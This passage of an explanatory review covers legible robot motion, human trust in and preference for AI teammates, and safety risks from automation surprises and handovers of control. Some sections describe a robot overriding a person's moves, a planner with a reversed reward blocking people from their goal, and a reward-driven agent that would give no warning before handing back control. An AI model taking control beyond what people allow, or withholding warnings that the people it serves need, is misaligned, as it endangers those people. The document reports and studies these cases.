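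In the test of predictability, other participants learned the goal first, drew the path they expected and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. On average the predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher. The difference was clear for the dot. For the human, the paper claims the same result but prints a p-value of 0.28, which would not support it. For HERB, the legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as the predictable one.

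The researchers then asked five newcomers how HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another expected it to be more careful than a human. A third thought it would move one joint at a time, a fourth that it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth that it would push against the other object for support. The formula requires a single cost function for the observer, but each of these people evidently had a different one. A reach that is optimal by the robot's cost function may therefore be neither legible nor predictable to a particular person.

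### When exaggeration goes too far

Nothing in the formula limits how much the robot exaggerates. In the example with two shades, moving further sideways keeps raising the probability of the right-hand shade, even though it also increases the waste. The formula doesn't account for this waste because it divides all the probability between the two shades, so an observer can never conclude that the robot wants neither.

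Suppose the observer also gives a fixed weight of 0.1 to the possibility that the robot is broken or doing something else.

| Movement so far | Probability of right, two goals only | Probability of right, "neither" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit straight | 69% | 65% |
| 1 unit sideways | 77% | 68% |
| 3 units straight | 96% | 87% |
| 3 units sideways | 96% | 56% |

A little exaggeration still helps, but after three units sideways she puts the probability of "neither" above 40%. Even with only two goals, the long detour has no advantage by then, because the straight reach has made the goal just as clear.

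Dragan and Srinivasa handle this by limiting the cost of a path and looking for the most legible path within that limit. They call the permitted range a *trust region*, a term from optimisation that doesn't refer to trust in the robot. To find a sensible limit, they showed people videos of the dot following one of seven paths, from the most predictable to one with a limit of 320 on their cost scale. Across the 297 usable answers, legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. They had expected it to fall again, but found no significant drop.

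Most people who saw the wildest path had stopped the video either near the beginning or at the end, which suggested that the middle confused them. So the researchers showed 90 more people only the first half of a path and asked what the goal was, how confident they were, and whether the dot might be heading for neither object. People were more confident when the limit was 40 than with the most predictable path or the wildest one. (The p-value printed for the comparison between 40 and 320 is 0.45, which does not fit its test statistic and looks like a misprint for 0.045.) The difference was much clearer on the last question, where people who saw the wildest path believed significantly more strongly that the dot was heading for neither object.

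### Working beside a legible robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) compared predictable, legible and *functional* motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot. Functional motion reaches the goal and avoids collisions, but it isn't planned around how it looks to people. Participants had to infer the robot's goal from its movement and act on it, rather than just guess the goal from a video. The researchers measured how the task went and how participants felt about it.

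Collaboration was more fluent with legible motion than with predictable motion. Functional motion could harm coordination, which made the task less efficient and gave people a worse impression of the collaboration. According to the summary in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026), participants also felt a greater sense of collaboration with the legible robot and significantly preferred it to the predictable and functional ones.

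The predictable robot in the experiment took the most efficient path. The functional robot, whose planner only had to arrive without hitting anything, was the one that harmed the collaboration, so the experiment does not set efficient movement against considerate movement. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded solely for arriving safely, with little discounting of later rewards, could also take an odd path, because many paths would earn almost the same return. Adding a penalty for effort or delay would push it towards the predictable path but would not be enough to make it legible.

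### Legibility as a reward

The robots in these motion studies followed planned paths. Several groups have since adapted the idea to agents that learn, usually by replacing path costs with action values. Suppose shades and bulbs are at opposite ends of the rack, and the worker does not know which the lamp robot is fetching. Going straight ahead has an action value of 9 for either errand. Swinging left has a value of 8.5 if the robot is fetching shades, but only 7.4 if it is fetching bulbs.

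One method, the Policy Legible Markov Decision Process, gives the agent a new reward that measures how strongly an action points to its actual errand. As Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the reward for an action *a* in state *s* when the agent has errand *n* is

e^(β·q_n(s, a)) / Σ e^(β·q_m(s, a))

Here q_n is the optimal action value for errand *n*, the sum runs over every errand *m* the agent might have, and β determines how sharply the reward distinguishes between errands. At β = 1, a robot whose errand is to collect shades earns 0.5 for going straight ahead and 0.75 for swinging left. An agent trained on this reward no longer maximises the number of lamps, which affects the reward only through the q values. Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to guarantee the method's completeness, meaning that the agent will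 always find a way to its goal.

Persiani and Hellström (2021), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, keep the original action values and add a correction after training:

Q_leg = Q + α · ln P_H

P_H is the probability that the observer would assign to the agent's actual policy after seeing the action, and α sets how much weight that probability gets. If P_H is again 50% for going ahead and 75% for swinging left, then at α = 1 the corrected values are 8.31 and 8.21, so the robot still goes straight. At α = 2 they are 7.61 and 7.92, so it swings left. The correction matters most when the best action is also likely under some other policy, and changes little when that action already makes the agent's policy clear.

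This version does not need a goal location, which earlier methods did. Persiani and Hellström trained an agent to travel through tunnels, earning a point on every cell of its own colour and losing ten for hitting an obstacle. Other colours made no difference to its reward, so the ordinary agent walked over them freely. The legible agent avoided them, because walking on red suggests an agent that wants red. *The Mirror Agent Model* gives the results for different values of α:

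| α | Legibility | Tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 87% |

At the highest setting of α, the agent lost only a little of the reward from its own colour, but it hit obstacles in 13% of tunnels instead of 1%. Most of the gain in legibility had already come by α = 1.

The observer in these tests was a simulation that used the agent's own network to judge what each policy would do. A worker at the bench has no such network and may be unable to tell which of two movements has the higher value for fetching bulbs. Both methods also evaluate each action separately, whereas a person remembers the movements that came before. *The Mirror Agent Model* reports a study with people, but it concerned what a robot should tell them. Participants guessed the robot's goal from descriptions of its planned actions,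 and did so much sooner when the robot began with the most informative actions than when it described the plan from start to finish or in reverse. That result does not show whether people can infer what the agent intends from its path through a tunnel.

### What it costs depends on the task

Persiani and Hellström study legibility in planners, which search for a sequence of actions instead of learning a policy. Their program generates up to 200 plans for a task and picks the one with the best balance of legibility and length. They ran it on ten problems in each of nine standard domains, with four possible goals per problem, and again used a simulated observer. They leave tests with people to future work.

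With no penalty for length and an observer who saw every action, the results varied widely:

| Domain | Legibility compared with the optimal plan | Length compared with the optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting places on a campus | 1.32 times | 1.10 times |
| Kitchen tasks | 1.43 times | 1.26 times |
| Moving on a grid | 1.03 times | 1.35 times |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 times | 6.24 times |
| Intruding into a computer network | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |

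On the campus, the planner made its goal considerably clearer by taking a few extra steps. In the network task, it found no plan clearer than the optimal one. With the blocks, it could raise its score by repeating loops of actions that suited its own goal better than the others, which made its plans about six times as long. A person watching a robot stack and unstack the same blocks would probably decide it was broken, as the people who watched the wildest dot began to suspect. A strong enough penalty for length removed the loops, but also nearly all of the gain in legibility.

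Persiani and Hellström add that a robot must judge legibility using the observer's model of the task. In their example, a scout robot moves through a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot's most legible route crosses some obstacles, because going around them would take it towards rooms that the commander might mistake for its destination. The route looks clear and purposeful on her map, though it is harder for the robot than it appears.

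### Leaders and followers

A legible path can reduce the total number of steps a team takes. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two agents on a grid who must meet at one of several exits. Only the leader knows which exit. If the leader takes its shortest route, its first five steps could lead to either of two exits, so the follower has to follow behind it, and together they make eighteen moves. If the leader takes a longer route that rules out the wrong exit early, the follower can cut across, and they need only sixteen. Their training method, which they tested in simulation, gives the leader a bonus whenever its action brings the follower's estimated belief closer to the true goal.

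The shortest route is optimal if the leader is alone or the follower already knows the exit. If the follower has to guess and the reward counts both agents' moves, the longer route is optimal. A leader trained with partners that infer its goal from its movements would not need a separate reward for legibility. Similarly, the lamp robot would have learned to give warnings if it had trained with a partner that looked up.

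In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) measured the effect in larger simulations. A leader knew the order in which the team had to collect six pieces of food, and a follower had to infer the next piece from the leader's movements. Neither could pick up food alone. The leader maximised the ordinary task reward in half of the runs and the legible reward described above in the other half. The follower was also a program, and it used the same kind of probabilistic inference that the legible leader assumed.

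Teams with a legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes tested, with about 250 runs per size. On the other two, the difference was about one step, such as 38 instead of 39 on the smallest grid. The follower identified each piece of food half a step to one step sooner on grids of up to 8 × 8 squares, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger grids, because a leader with more room has more ways to distinguish its target from the others.

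The same researchers then had the pair hunt seven fleeing prey in a set order. On a 10 × 10 grid, the legible leader's team caught them all in about 90 steps and the other team in about 113. On the two larger grids, the teams took the same time, roughly 135 steps on the middle grid and 315 on the largest. On the middle grid, the follower still worked out the next target faster with the legible leader, but this no longer shortened the hunt. Faria and colleagues suspect that a leader who heads straight for its target gives the prey less chance to cluster, which makes up for the follower's confusion. They propose that a leader signal its target while the prey are scattered and chase directly once they begin to bunch together. The follower would then also have to work out which style the leader was using.

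## Do people trust and prefer partners they can anticipate?

The follower in Faria and colleagues' hunts was a program, so a confusing leader could only make it take extra steps. A person also forms an opinion of her partner, which affects whether she acts on its signals, checks its work or stops cooperating. Studies with people therefore record several things besides the score.

### Score, trust, understanding and preference

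The *team score* is what the pair achieves together, such as how many lamps they finish. *Trust*, as John Lee and Katrina See define it, is a person's attitude that an agent will help her achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she has something to lose. *Understanding* covers whether she knows what the agent intends and whether it seems to know what she intends. *Preference* is which partner she would rather work with.

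A worker's ability to predict a robot, her trust in it and her preference for it don't always go together. If the lamp robot drops every tenth shade, the worker can predict the drop exactly and still not trust the robot with that shade. If it never makes a mistake but takes detours she can't explain, she may trust it without understanding it. She may also prefer a slower robot because it leaves her the part of the job she enjoys.

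### Why more trust is not always better

Suppose the robot fits the shade correctly on 90% of ordinary lamps but only 60% of a new model. Checking a lamp takes the worker one minute, and repairing a fault she misses takes five. If she skips the check, repairs take an average of 0.5 minutes per ordinary lamp and 2 minutes per new one, so she should check only the new model.

If she believes the robot is right 95% of the time, she checks nothing and loses an extra minute on every new lamp. Believing it is right half the time leads her to check everything, which wastes half a minute on every ordinary lamp. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the agent is.

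A worker who knows only the robot's average reliability can't tell which lamps to check. If she handles equal numbers of both models, that average is 75%, and applying it to every lamp will lead her to check them all, because skipping the check is worthwhile only above 80%. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, use the term *trust resolution* for whether the situations in which a person trusts a system match the situations it can handle.

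Questionnaires usually measure how much people trust a robot, but not whether it deserves that trust. A high rating is therefore good only if the trust is deserved, since misplaced trust can be dangerous. Comfort carries the same risk, as when people stood too close to Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arm.

### Equal scores and a clear favourite

Siu and colleagues compared two partners for people playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. One was SmartBot, a program of hand-written rules that scored higher when paired with a copy of itself than any other rule-based Hanabi program. The other was the reinforcement learning agent trained with Other-Play, the shuffling method designed for unfamiliar partners. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

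Twenty-nine adults took part by video call. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers balanced the order across participants. After every game, participants rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

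The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709), though with only 29 people this doesn't prove that they were equal. In the direct comparisons, however, people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred it, trusted it more, understood it more and felt better understood by it, and they rated it the better player, more reliable and better at understanding the game. Neither agent was clearly favoured on the eighth question, about mental workload. Some people found the learned agent less demanding, but their comments showed that this was often because they had given up on working with it.

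Many complaints concerned hints that the agent seemed to ignore. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one participant said. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reports in an article about the study that another participant got a headache from the stress. A third thought that the rule-based agent was dumb but workable, and that the learned agent knew the rules but did not play like a teammate.

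Scoring higher with the learned agent did not necessarily lead people to prefer it. Three participants reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with the learned agent. Over three games, they scored totals of 57, 68 and 70 with that agent, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. When asked which agent they preferred, all three gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot.

The dislike came mainly from experienced players. The 19 self-rated experts gave the learned agent lower marks than the 10 novices did, while the two groups gave SmartBot about the same marks. Novices rated the two agents similarly. The gap between experts and novices on the learned agent was 0.75 standard deviations for the statement "the team is playing well". It was more than one standard deviation, a large effect, for teamwork, comfort, and how well player and agent understood each other.

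The study is weaker evidence about predictability itself. The researchers measured predictability by asking whether an agent was "reliable", but a partner that keeps making good, surprising moves is also reliable in the everyday sense. They also compared only two agents, which differed in much more than how easy they were to anticipate.

### Which agents get good ratings?

The group's larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), looked for properties of an agent that predict how people will rate it. Ideally, a designer could calculate these properties from games between AI agents and use them as a reward in training, when asking people would take too long.

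The researchers tested eight Hanabi agents, including SmartBot, the Other-Play agent, three levels of off-belief learning and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. The analysis covers 241 people, who each played four games with one agent and four with another. The first game with each agent was practice. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score.

The *teamwork rating*, from 0 to 35, is the sum of people's answers to six questions about teamwork, how well each partner understood the other, trust, predictability and how well the team would do in future. The table shows how strongly the rating correlated with each property. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means there is none. The researchers calculated everything with and without RandomBot because it was so unlike the others.

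| Property of the agent | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05* |
| Diversity of actions | −0.09* | 0.30 |
| Diversity of action-and-reply pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Coordination from one move to the next | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Context independence | −0.03* | −0.22 |
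| Discards a card it knows would fit | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Plays a card it knows won't fit | 0.33 | 0.06* |
| Plays a card it knows would fit | 0.42 | 0.17 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Without RandomBot, the score that a person achieved with an agent predicted her rating less well than the diversity of the agent's actions did. *Diversity of actions* is the entropy of the agent's choices over many games:

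H = −Σ p · ln p

Here p is the share of moves in which the agent takes a given action, and the sum runs over the 20 possible actions. The level 2 off-belief agent had an entropy of 2.82, about the same as choosing evenly among 17 actions. HolmesBot, a rule-based program, had an entropy of 2.56, about the same as choosing evenly among 13.

This does not mean that people like unpredictable partners, because a partner's actions can be both diverse and predictable. If the lamp robot alternates between the bench shade and the rack, it uses each action half the time, which is the greatest diversity two actions allow. But a worker who has just seen one action knows which comes next, so the robot's entropy rate is zero. Siu and colleagues suggest that a wide range of moves may reflect a more sophisticated strategy. A Hanabi partner that discarded a card on every turn would have no diversity, and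 people would not want to play with it.

*Coordination from one move to the next* measures how much one player's action reveals about what the partner does next. On a fitted curve, ratings were highest at middle values of this measure. RandomBot scored lowest on this measure, while HolmesBot and an agent trained with a method called Any-Play scored highest. People may have been unable to follow the close coordination of those two agents.

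An agent has high *context independence* if it uses each action in only one situation. People tended to prefer agents with lower context independence. Hanabi has only 20 actions and far more situations, so a useful hint has to mean different things at different times.

The last three rows of the table concern obvious mistakes and obvious good moves. For every extra percentage point of turns in which an agent discarded a card it knew would fit, the teamwork rating was about 9 points lower. This is an extrapolation, because no agent except RandomBot did this in more than about 0.5% of turns. Across that range, the predicted difference is 4.5 points. The odd positive figure for playing cards that won't fit is also due to RandomBot, whose games ended so early that it rarely knew enough about a card for the move to count as a known mistake.

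Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the clicks after the agent played a card, 43% were for cards that its information showed would not fit. Of the clicks after it discarded one, only 13% were for cards that its information showed would fit. So most of the discards people questioned were not obvious mistakes of this kind.

These correlations are all weak. Score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, diversity of actions for 9% and coordination for 11%. Every property except the score with the person has only one value per agent, so without RandomBot those correlations rest on seven agents, however many people rated them. The agents differed in many ways at once, and the researchers could not separate the properties statistically. Predictability was also one of the six questions in the rating, so the study can't show how much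 it contributed by itself to people's opinions.

People gave some of their highest ratings to off-belief agents, which start from the literal meaning of hints, so people don't object to learned partners in general. They gave low ratings to the Other-Play and Any-Play agents, although these had the best scores with unrelated AI agents.

In the 2025 study, SmartBot's rating was comparable to the Other-Play agent's. The paper presents this as agreement with the 2021 result, but participants in 2021 clearly preferred SmartBot. The difference may come from the participants' experience. Most people in 2021 called themselves experts, while in 2025 only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7. Since novices in 2021 rated the two agents similarly, a sample with more novices should show a weaker preference for SmartBot.

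### Letting people choose the agent's habits

A designer could also let the person decide how the agent behaves. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tried this in Overcooked, the game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Their method, *Behavior Shaping*, adds three adjustable terms to the agent's reward:

reward = R + w₁ · (delivers a dish) + w₂ · (puts an onion in a pot) + w₃ · (puts soup in a dish)

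R is 1 when either cook delivers a dish. Each bracket is 1 when the agent itself does that job and 0 otherwise. During training, the program draws new weights at random for every game and gives them to the agent, so a single policy learns many styles of play.

In the experiments, a weight of −1 meant "discourage", 0 "neutral" and 1 "encourage". If the person discourages deliveries, a dish the agent delivers earns it a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, but a dish she delivers still earns it 1. The agent then does best by leaving deliveries to her. It is still optimising, but she knows why it walks past the finished soup, because she chose the weight.

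The first experiment tested whether such an agent is a good partner when nobody can adjust it. In ten pairs of short rounds, 59 people played with a Behavior Shaping agent on neutral settings and with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. Teams scored significantly higher with the Behavior Shaping agent in four of the five kitchens, and most people preferred it in the same four. In the fifth kitchen, one cook does all three jobs in the formula, so varying the weights added little variety to the other cook's training.

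A second experiment, with 116 people, separated control from information. Everyone played three rounds with each of three versions of the agent in each of two kitchens. With one version, people set two controls, one for putting onions in the pot and one for dishing up and delivering. With another, they could see the settings but not change them. With the third, the settings were hidden. After each round, people rated their partner on a 21-step scale. McDonald and Gonzalez then estimated how each version differed from the one with hidden settings if the score was the same:

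| Version | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, fixed settings | +1.76 | +0.39* | +0.18* |
| Settings chosen by the person | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Showing people the settings made the agent seem more predictable, but they did not enjoy working with it significantly more or find it significantly more effective. Letting them choose the settings improved both ratings. When McDonald and Gonzalez directly compared the two versions with visible settings, they found no difference in predictability, but participants rated the controllable agent as more effective and more enjoyable to work with. Having control increased enjoyment slightly more than delivering one extra dish did.

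This is the clearest evidence here that predictability and liking are separate. Predictability still mattered somewhat, since people rated an agent higher on all three questions when they thought it had followed its settings. For effectiveness and enjoyment, the difference was larger when they had chosen the settings themselves. But some of the benefit of control may come simply from getting a partner with the habits one wants. The analysis adjusted for the settings, but not for how well they suited each person.

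In the final round, people could choose any of the three versions, and most chose the one they could control. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage the agent to do one job and discourage it from doing the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people will accept a lower score for a more predictable partner, because an agent with one job is easier to anticipate. This division also gives the person her own job, which she may value for reasons other than predictability.

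### Was unpredictability what people disliked?

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested another explanation. In their game, a person and an agent collect points by intercepting targets that drift across a circular field. A coloured marker shows which target each is chasing, so the person can always see where the agent is going. The agents were programs that planned their moves and were not trained with reinforcement learning.

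One agent, called Ignorant, planned the best sequence of up to three targets without regard to the person. Another, called Omit, planned the same way but left out targets the person was already heading for. Each of the 287 participants played with two of the five agents and chose which one they preferred, once with few targets on the field and once with many, in either order.

When targets were scarce, teams with the Ignorant agent scored highest, closely followed by teams with the Omit agent. When targets were plentiful, Omit teams were slightly ahead, but not significantly. People chose Ignorant in only 20% of comparisons with scarce targets and 23% with plentiful ones, while they chose Omit in 65% and 62%. Yet they felt they understood the intentions of all five agents equally well.

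The person's score and the agent's score did not predict the choice. People preferred agents whose score was close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that took targets they were already chasing. The Ignorant agent and the proactive robot at the dish rack were both easy to anticipate, and people disliked both because they ignored what the person was doing.

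When there were many targets, people were more likely to choose the agent whose intentions they felt they understood better. But a transparent, efficient partner can still be unpopular if it takes over the person's work.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) asked 94 students to play two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a reinforcement learning agent called Rainbow. The students then rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. The person averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. The gap between the two agents was 1.22 standard deviations.

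On the scale item closest to predictability, the human partner and Piers both averaged 3.7, and Rainbow averaged 2.3. Piers, the rule-based agent, therefore seemed as predictable as the human, but students still found the human somewhat more cooperative. They learned whether their partner was human after the games but before the ratings, so that knowledge may have affected the result.

Rainbow's low rating has at least two possible causes. The students may have found it hard to anticipate, or they may have thought it played badly. Rainbow had learned Hanabi by playing only with Piers, and Attig and colleagues note that agents trained with one partner tend to make more mistakes and lose more games with others. Ratings of cooperativity were closely related both to how competent a partner seemed and to how transparent and predictable it seemed, so we can't separate the two causes using these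 data.

People often prefer an agent that clearly produces better results. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three agents, one of which predicted its partner's intentions. Teams with that agent averaged 476 points, against 370 and 356 with the others, and 48 people ranked it first. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' kitchen experiment, one agent led to both higher scores and less frustration. People in these experiments may have liked the score, the way the agent adapted to them, or both.

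Winning can affect trust too. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) covers 21 games that people played with an AI teammate. Those who won rated their trust in it at 3.36 on average, compared with 2.44 for those who lost or drew. This is only suggestive because there were so few games, and a better teammate might have earned more trust as well as more wins.

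In most of these results, people tend to prefer the higher-scoring partner when the two partners' scores clearly differ. When the scores are close, their preference depends on other things, including whether a partner makes obvious mistakes, ignores hints or takes over the person's part of the job. The three high scorers who still preferred SmartBot are exceptions.

### Would practice remove the dislike?

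None of these experiments gave people long to get used to an agent. In the Hanabi studies, people played two to four games with each partner. Scores in the 2021 experiment rose between the first and second set of games, which suggests that people were still learning, but doesn't show that they were coming to like the learned agent more.

The experts at the game were the most critical. Drawing on research into how experts make decisions, Siu and colleagues suggest that experts recognise familiar situations and respond without working everything out afresh, so a partner that doesn't behave like other players makes much of their knowledge useless. As support, they point out that more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with the Other-Play agent. However, the two correlations between experience and score, 0.25 and 0.19, are too close to be convincing evidence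 of a difference.

Practice with a particular agent might help more than practice with the game. A person could learn what the agent's odd hints mean, as newcomers to the Hanabi community learn the finesse. But she would have to keep paying attention to the hints, and several participants had stopped trying. Skill may also improve sooner than trust, as it seemed to with Käppler and colleagues' hand-following robot.

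Explanations could help people trust an agent sooner. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that people might come to trust the learned agent if it could explain its moves, even if its decisions stayed the same. More trust would be an improvement only if people had trusted the agent too little before. An explanation that makes a bad move sound reasonable raises trust without making the agent more reliable, and the person stops checking moves that she should check.

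### From card games to work

Hosea Siu, the lead researcher of both Hanabi studies, expects experts in real operations to dislike AI partners as the Hanabi experts did. In the laboratory's article, he gives the example of an AI assistant for missile defence, whose users would have 25 years of experience. The 2021 paper, however, warns against generalising beyond Hanabi.

Hanabi was a useful test because it allows so little communication that people can judge a partner only by its moves and the results. In most workplaces, though, a worker can ask a colleague what a movement was for, and she may spend months beside the same robot. She usually can't choose her robot, so if she dislikes it, she might check it more or work more slowly instead of switching to another.

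Some findings may reverse in other tasks. Siu and colleagues point out that people favoured diverse actions in Hanabi but might want a highly repetitive partner for a manufacturing task. They think preferences for higher scores and fewer obvious mistakes are more likely to carry over. But because no property strongly predicted people's ratings even in such a restricted game, they doubt that a general-purpose reward for good teamwork exists.

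Avoiding apparent mistakes can also rule out good moves, such as the detour round the blocked corridor. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators first took for an error and later called brilliant. People can admire an opponent's strange move afterwards, but someone whose teammate makes one has to decide what to do next without knowing whether it was a mistake. The discards that people disliked in Hanabi may sometimes have a purpose too, since discarding earns back a hint token.

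The closest thing to evidence from everyday use is a questionnaire that Attig and colleagues gave to 133 electric car drivers. The drivers rated Tesla's trip planner, which recommends routes and charging stops. Those who found it more cooperative also tended to accept it more (a correlation of 0.64) and to consider it more trustworthy (0.57). However, drivers can ignore a recommendation they find strange, while a worker beside a robot arm has to react to a movement that has already begun.

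## When does surprise become a safety problem?

Most surprises do no harm. Someone usually gets hurt only if she expects the wrong thing, acts on that expectation or freezes, and then notices too late to recover. A driver who dislikes a recommended charging stop can drive past it, but a worker beside a robot arm may have less than a second to move her hand.

Suppose the lamp robot nearly always turns to the rack at a certain point in the job, so the worker reaches across the bench for a screwdriver. This time the robot moves towards the shade on the bench. Its gripper is 40 centimetres from her hand and moving at half a metre per second, so it will arrive in 0.8 seconds. She needs 0.2 seconds to notice the movement, 0.4 to realise that the robot is not turning away and 0.3 to pull her hand back. That makes 0.9 seconds, so the gripper hits her hand.

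If she had known that the robot sometimes uses the bench shade, she might have recognised the movement in 0.1 seconds instead of 0.4, which would have left her 0.2 seconds to spare. A designer could also halve the arm's speed, which would give her 1.6 seconds, enough to escape even when the movement surprises her.

Much of the evidence about how surprise leads to harm comes from aircraft and decision aids that were not trained by reinforcement learning. It shows what people do when a machine acts against their expectations, but not how often a reinforcement learning agent would do so.

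### Control handed back too late

An automatic system can hide a growing problem by compensating for it. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how this happens in airliners. Ice or engine trouble makes the lift uneven, and the autopilot silently corrects for it. The flight seems normal to the crew until the autopilot nears its limit. They may then take over too late, or unprepared for the disturbance, and struggle to keep the aircraft steady. Woods and Sarter call this a *bumpy transfer of control* and report that it has contributed to several incidents and accidents.

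For example, if the necessary correction grows by one unit a minute and the autopilot can supply at most ten, the aircraft flies level for ten minutes. Then the pilots suddenly have to supply all ten units themselves, and eleven a minute later. An alarm at seven units would give them three minutes to prepare.

A single alarm is not a complete solution, because designers often set it to sound too early or too late. An alarm that sounds whenever the autopilot makes a correction would distract the crew. Woods and Sarter recommend feedback that increases in stages as the automation approaches its limits. They compare this with a well-coordinated human crew, in which the pilot flying would mention that the aircraft was getting harder to control.

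Engineers programmed these autopilots, and nobody claims their silence was optimal. But a reinforcement learning agent rewarded only for staying on course would gain no reward by giving a warning either. It earns the same reward whether holding the course takes little correction or all the correction available. If its training also treats the task as over once a person takes control, a crash ten seconds later does not lower its return.

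The amount of warning matters in a car too. In another invented example, a car travelling at 108 kilometres per hour (30 metres per second) returns control to its driver 150 metres, or five seconds, before a stationary lorry. If she spends three seconds looking up, taking the wheel and working out what is wrong, she has 60 metres left. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, she needs 75 metres to stop, so she hits the lorry at about 48 kilometres per hour. With two more seconds of warning, she would have had 120 metres left, enough to stop in time.

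A driver's reaction time alone does not show whether she has taken over safely. She may swerve within a second into a lane she has not checked, or take three seconds but brake smoothly and stop in time.

The handover also tends to come at a bad moment. Woods and Sarter point out that people have more to monitor and communicate when a situation becomes unusual, fast or critical, which they call the *escalation principle*. A machine that is awkward to work with therefore needs the most attention when people can least spare it. If it hands back control only when it can no longer handle the situation, the person takes over the hardest part of the job with the least preparation.

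### Robots that take control

A robot can also take control away from a person. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues studied this with a computer game in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024). Participants steered a robot across a frozen lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes and slippery squares. The person could identify slippery squares with 90% accuracy in clear areas but only 40% in fog, while the robot's accuracy was 75% everywhere, so each had good reason to overrule the other at times.

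Teams started with 80 points. They lost one for each step, ten for each fall and two for each use of a perfectly accurate sensor, and gained 30 for reaching the goal. After a fall, the team also had to start over. A 20-step trip without falls or sensor use therefore finished with 90 points.

In the first experiment, the robot was programmed to intervene if the person's move seemed likely to lead to danger or a longer route, but to give way if she kept insisting. The researchers compared five styles: never intervening, blocking the move, replacing it with the robot's own move, blocking with an explanation, and replacing with an explanation. Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers 29 of them.

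Teams scored highest when the robot took control and lowest when it never intervened. Yet most people ranked the robot that took control without explaining last. Most people preferred the robot that blocked a move and explained why, although explanations did not significantly improve the score. Natarajan and colleagues warn that people may eventually abandon a robot that always takes over. Their dislike then becomes a safety problem if the robot has been preventing accidents.

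A second experiment, with 28 new participants, 25 of whom were included in the analysis, tested a robot that adapted its interventions to each person. The robot estimated how likely the person was to comply, simulated ways the game could continue, and then decided whether and how to intervene. In a simple version of this estimate, the robot starts by treating all acceptance rates as equally likely. If a person accepts three of its first four interventions, it estimates a (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%, chance that she will accept the next one.

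Teams scored significantly higher with this robot than with the programmed rule, and participants trusted it more. Seventeen of the 25 ranked it first. People liked it even though its style of intervention depended on a hidden estimate, much like the lamp robot's decision to hand over a part. The experiment did not test whether they could predict what it would do.

Natarajan and colleagues describe the framework behind their method as Bayesian reinforcement learning, but their robot planned during the game rather than learning a fixed policy beforehand. It aimed for the highest score but relied on approximations, so its plans were not necessarily optimal. An agent that models people well can still be dangerous if its reward is wrong. When the researchers reversed the reward, the same planner kept people from reaching the goal so effectively that the scores were negative.

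The game paused for each move, so the study shows how people respond to losing control but not whether they can recover in time. The participants came from a university campus and played only two rounds with each robot.

### Automation surprises in the cockpit

Pilots can be in charge of an aircraft without knowing what it is about to do. Researchers call it an automation surprise when an automated flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect (Sarter, Woods and Billings, *Automation surprises*, 1997). Woods and Sarter draw on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots. Pilots typically asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?"

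Many surprises involve *modes*, settings that change how the autopilot interprets an input. For example, a number might set the angle of descent in one mode and the speed of descent in another. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can then enter an angle that the autopilot treats as a speed. The system may also change modes by itself, depending on its internal logic, earlier inputs and what its sensors detect.

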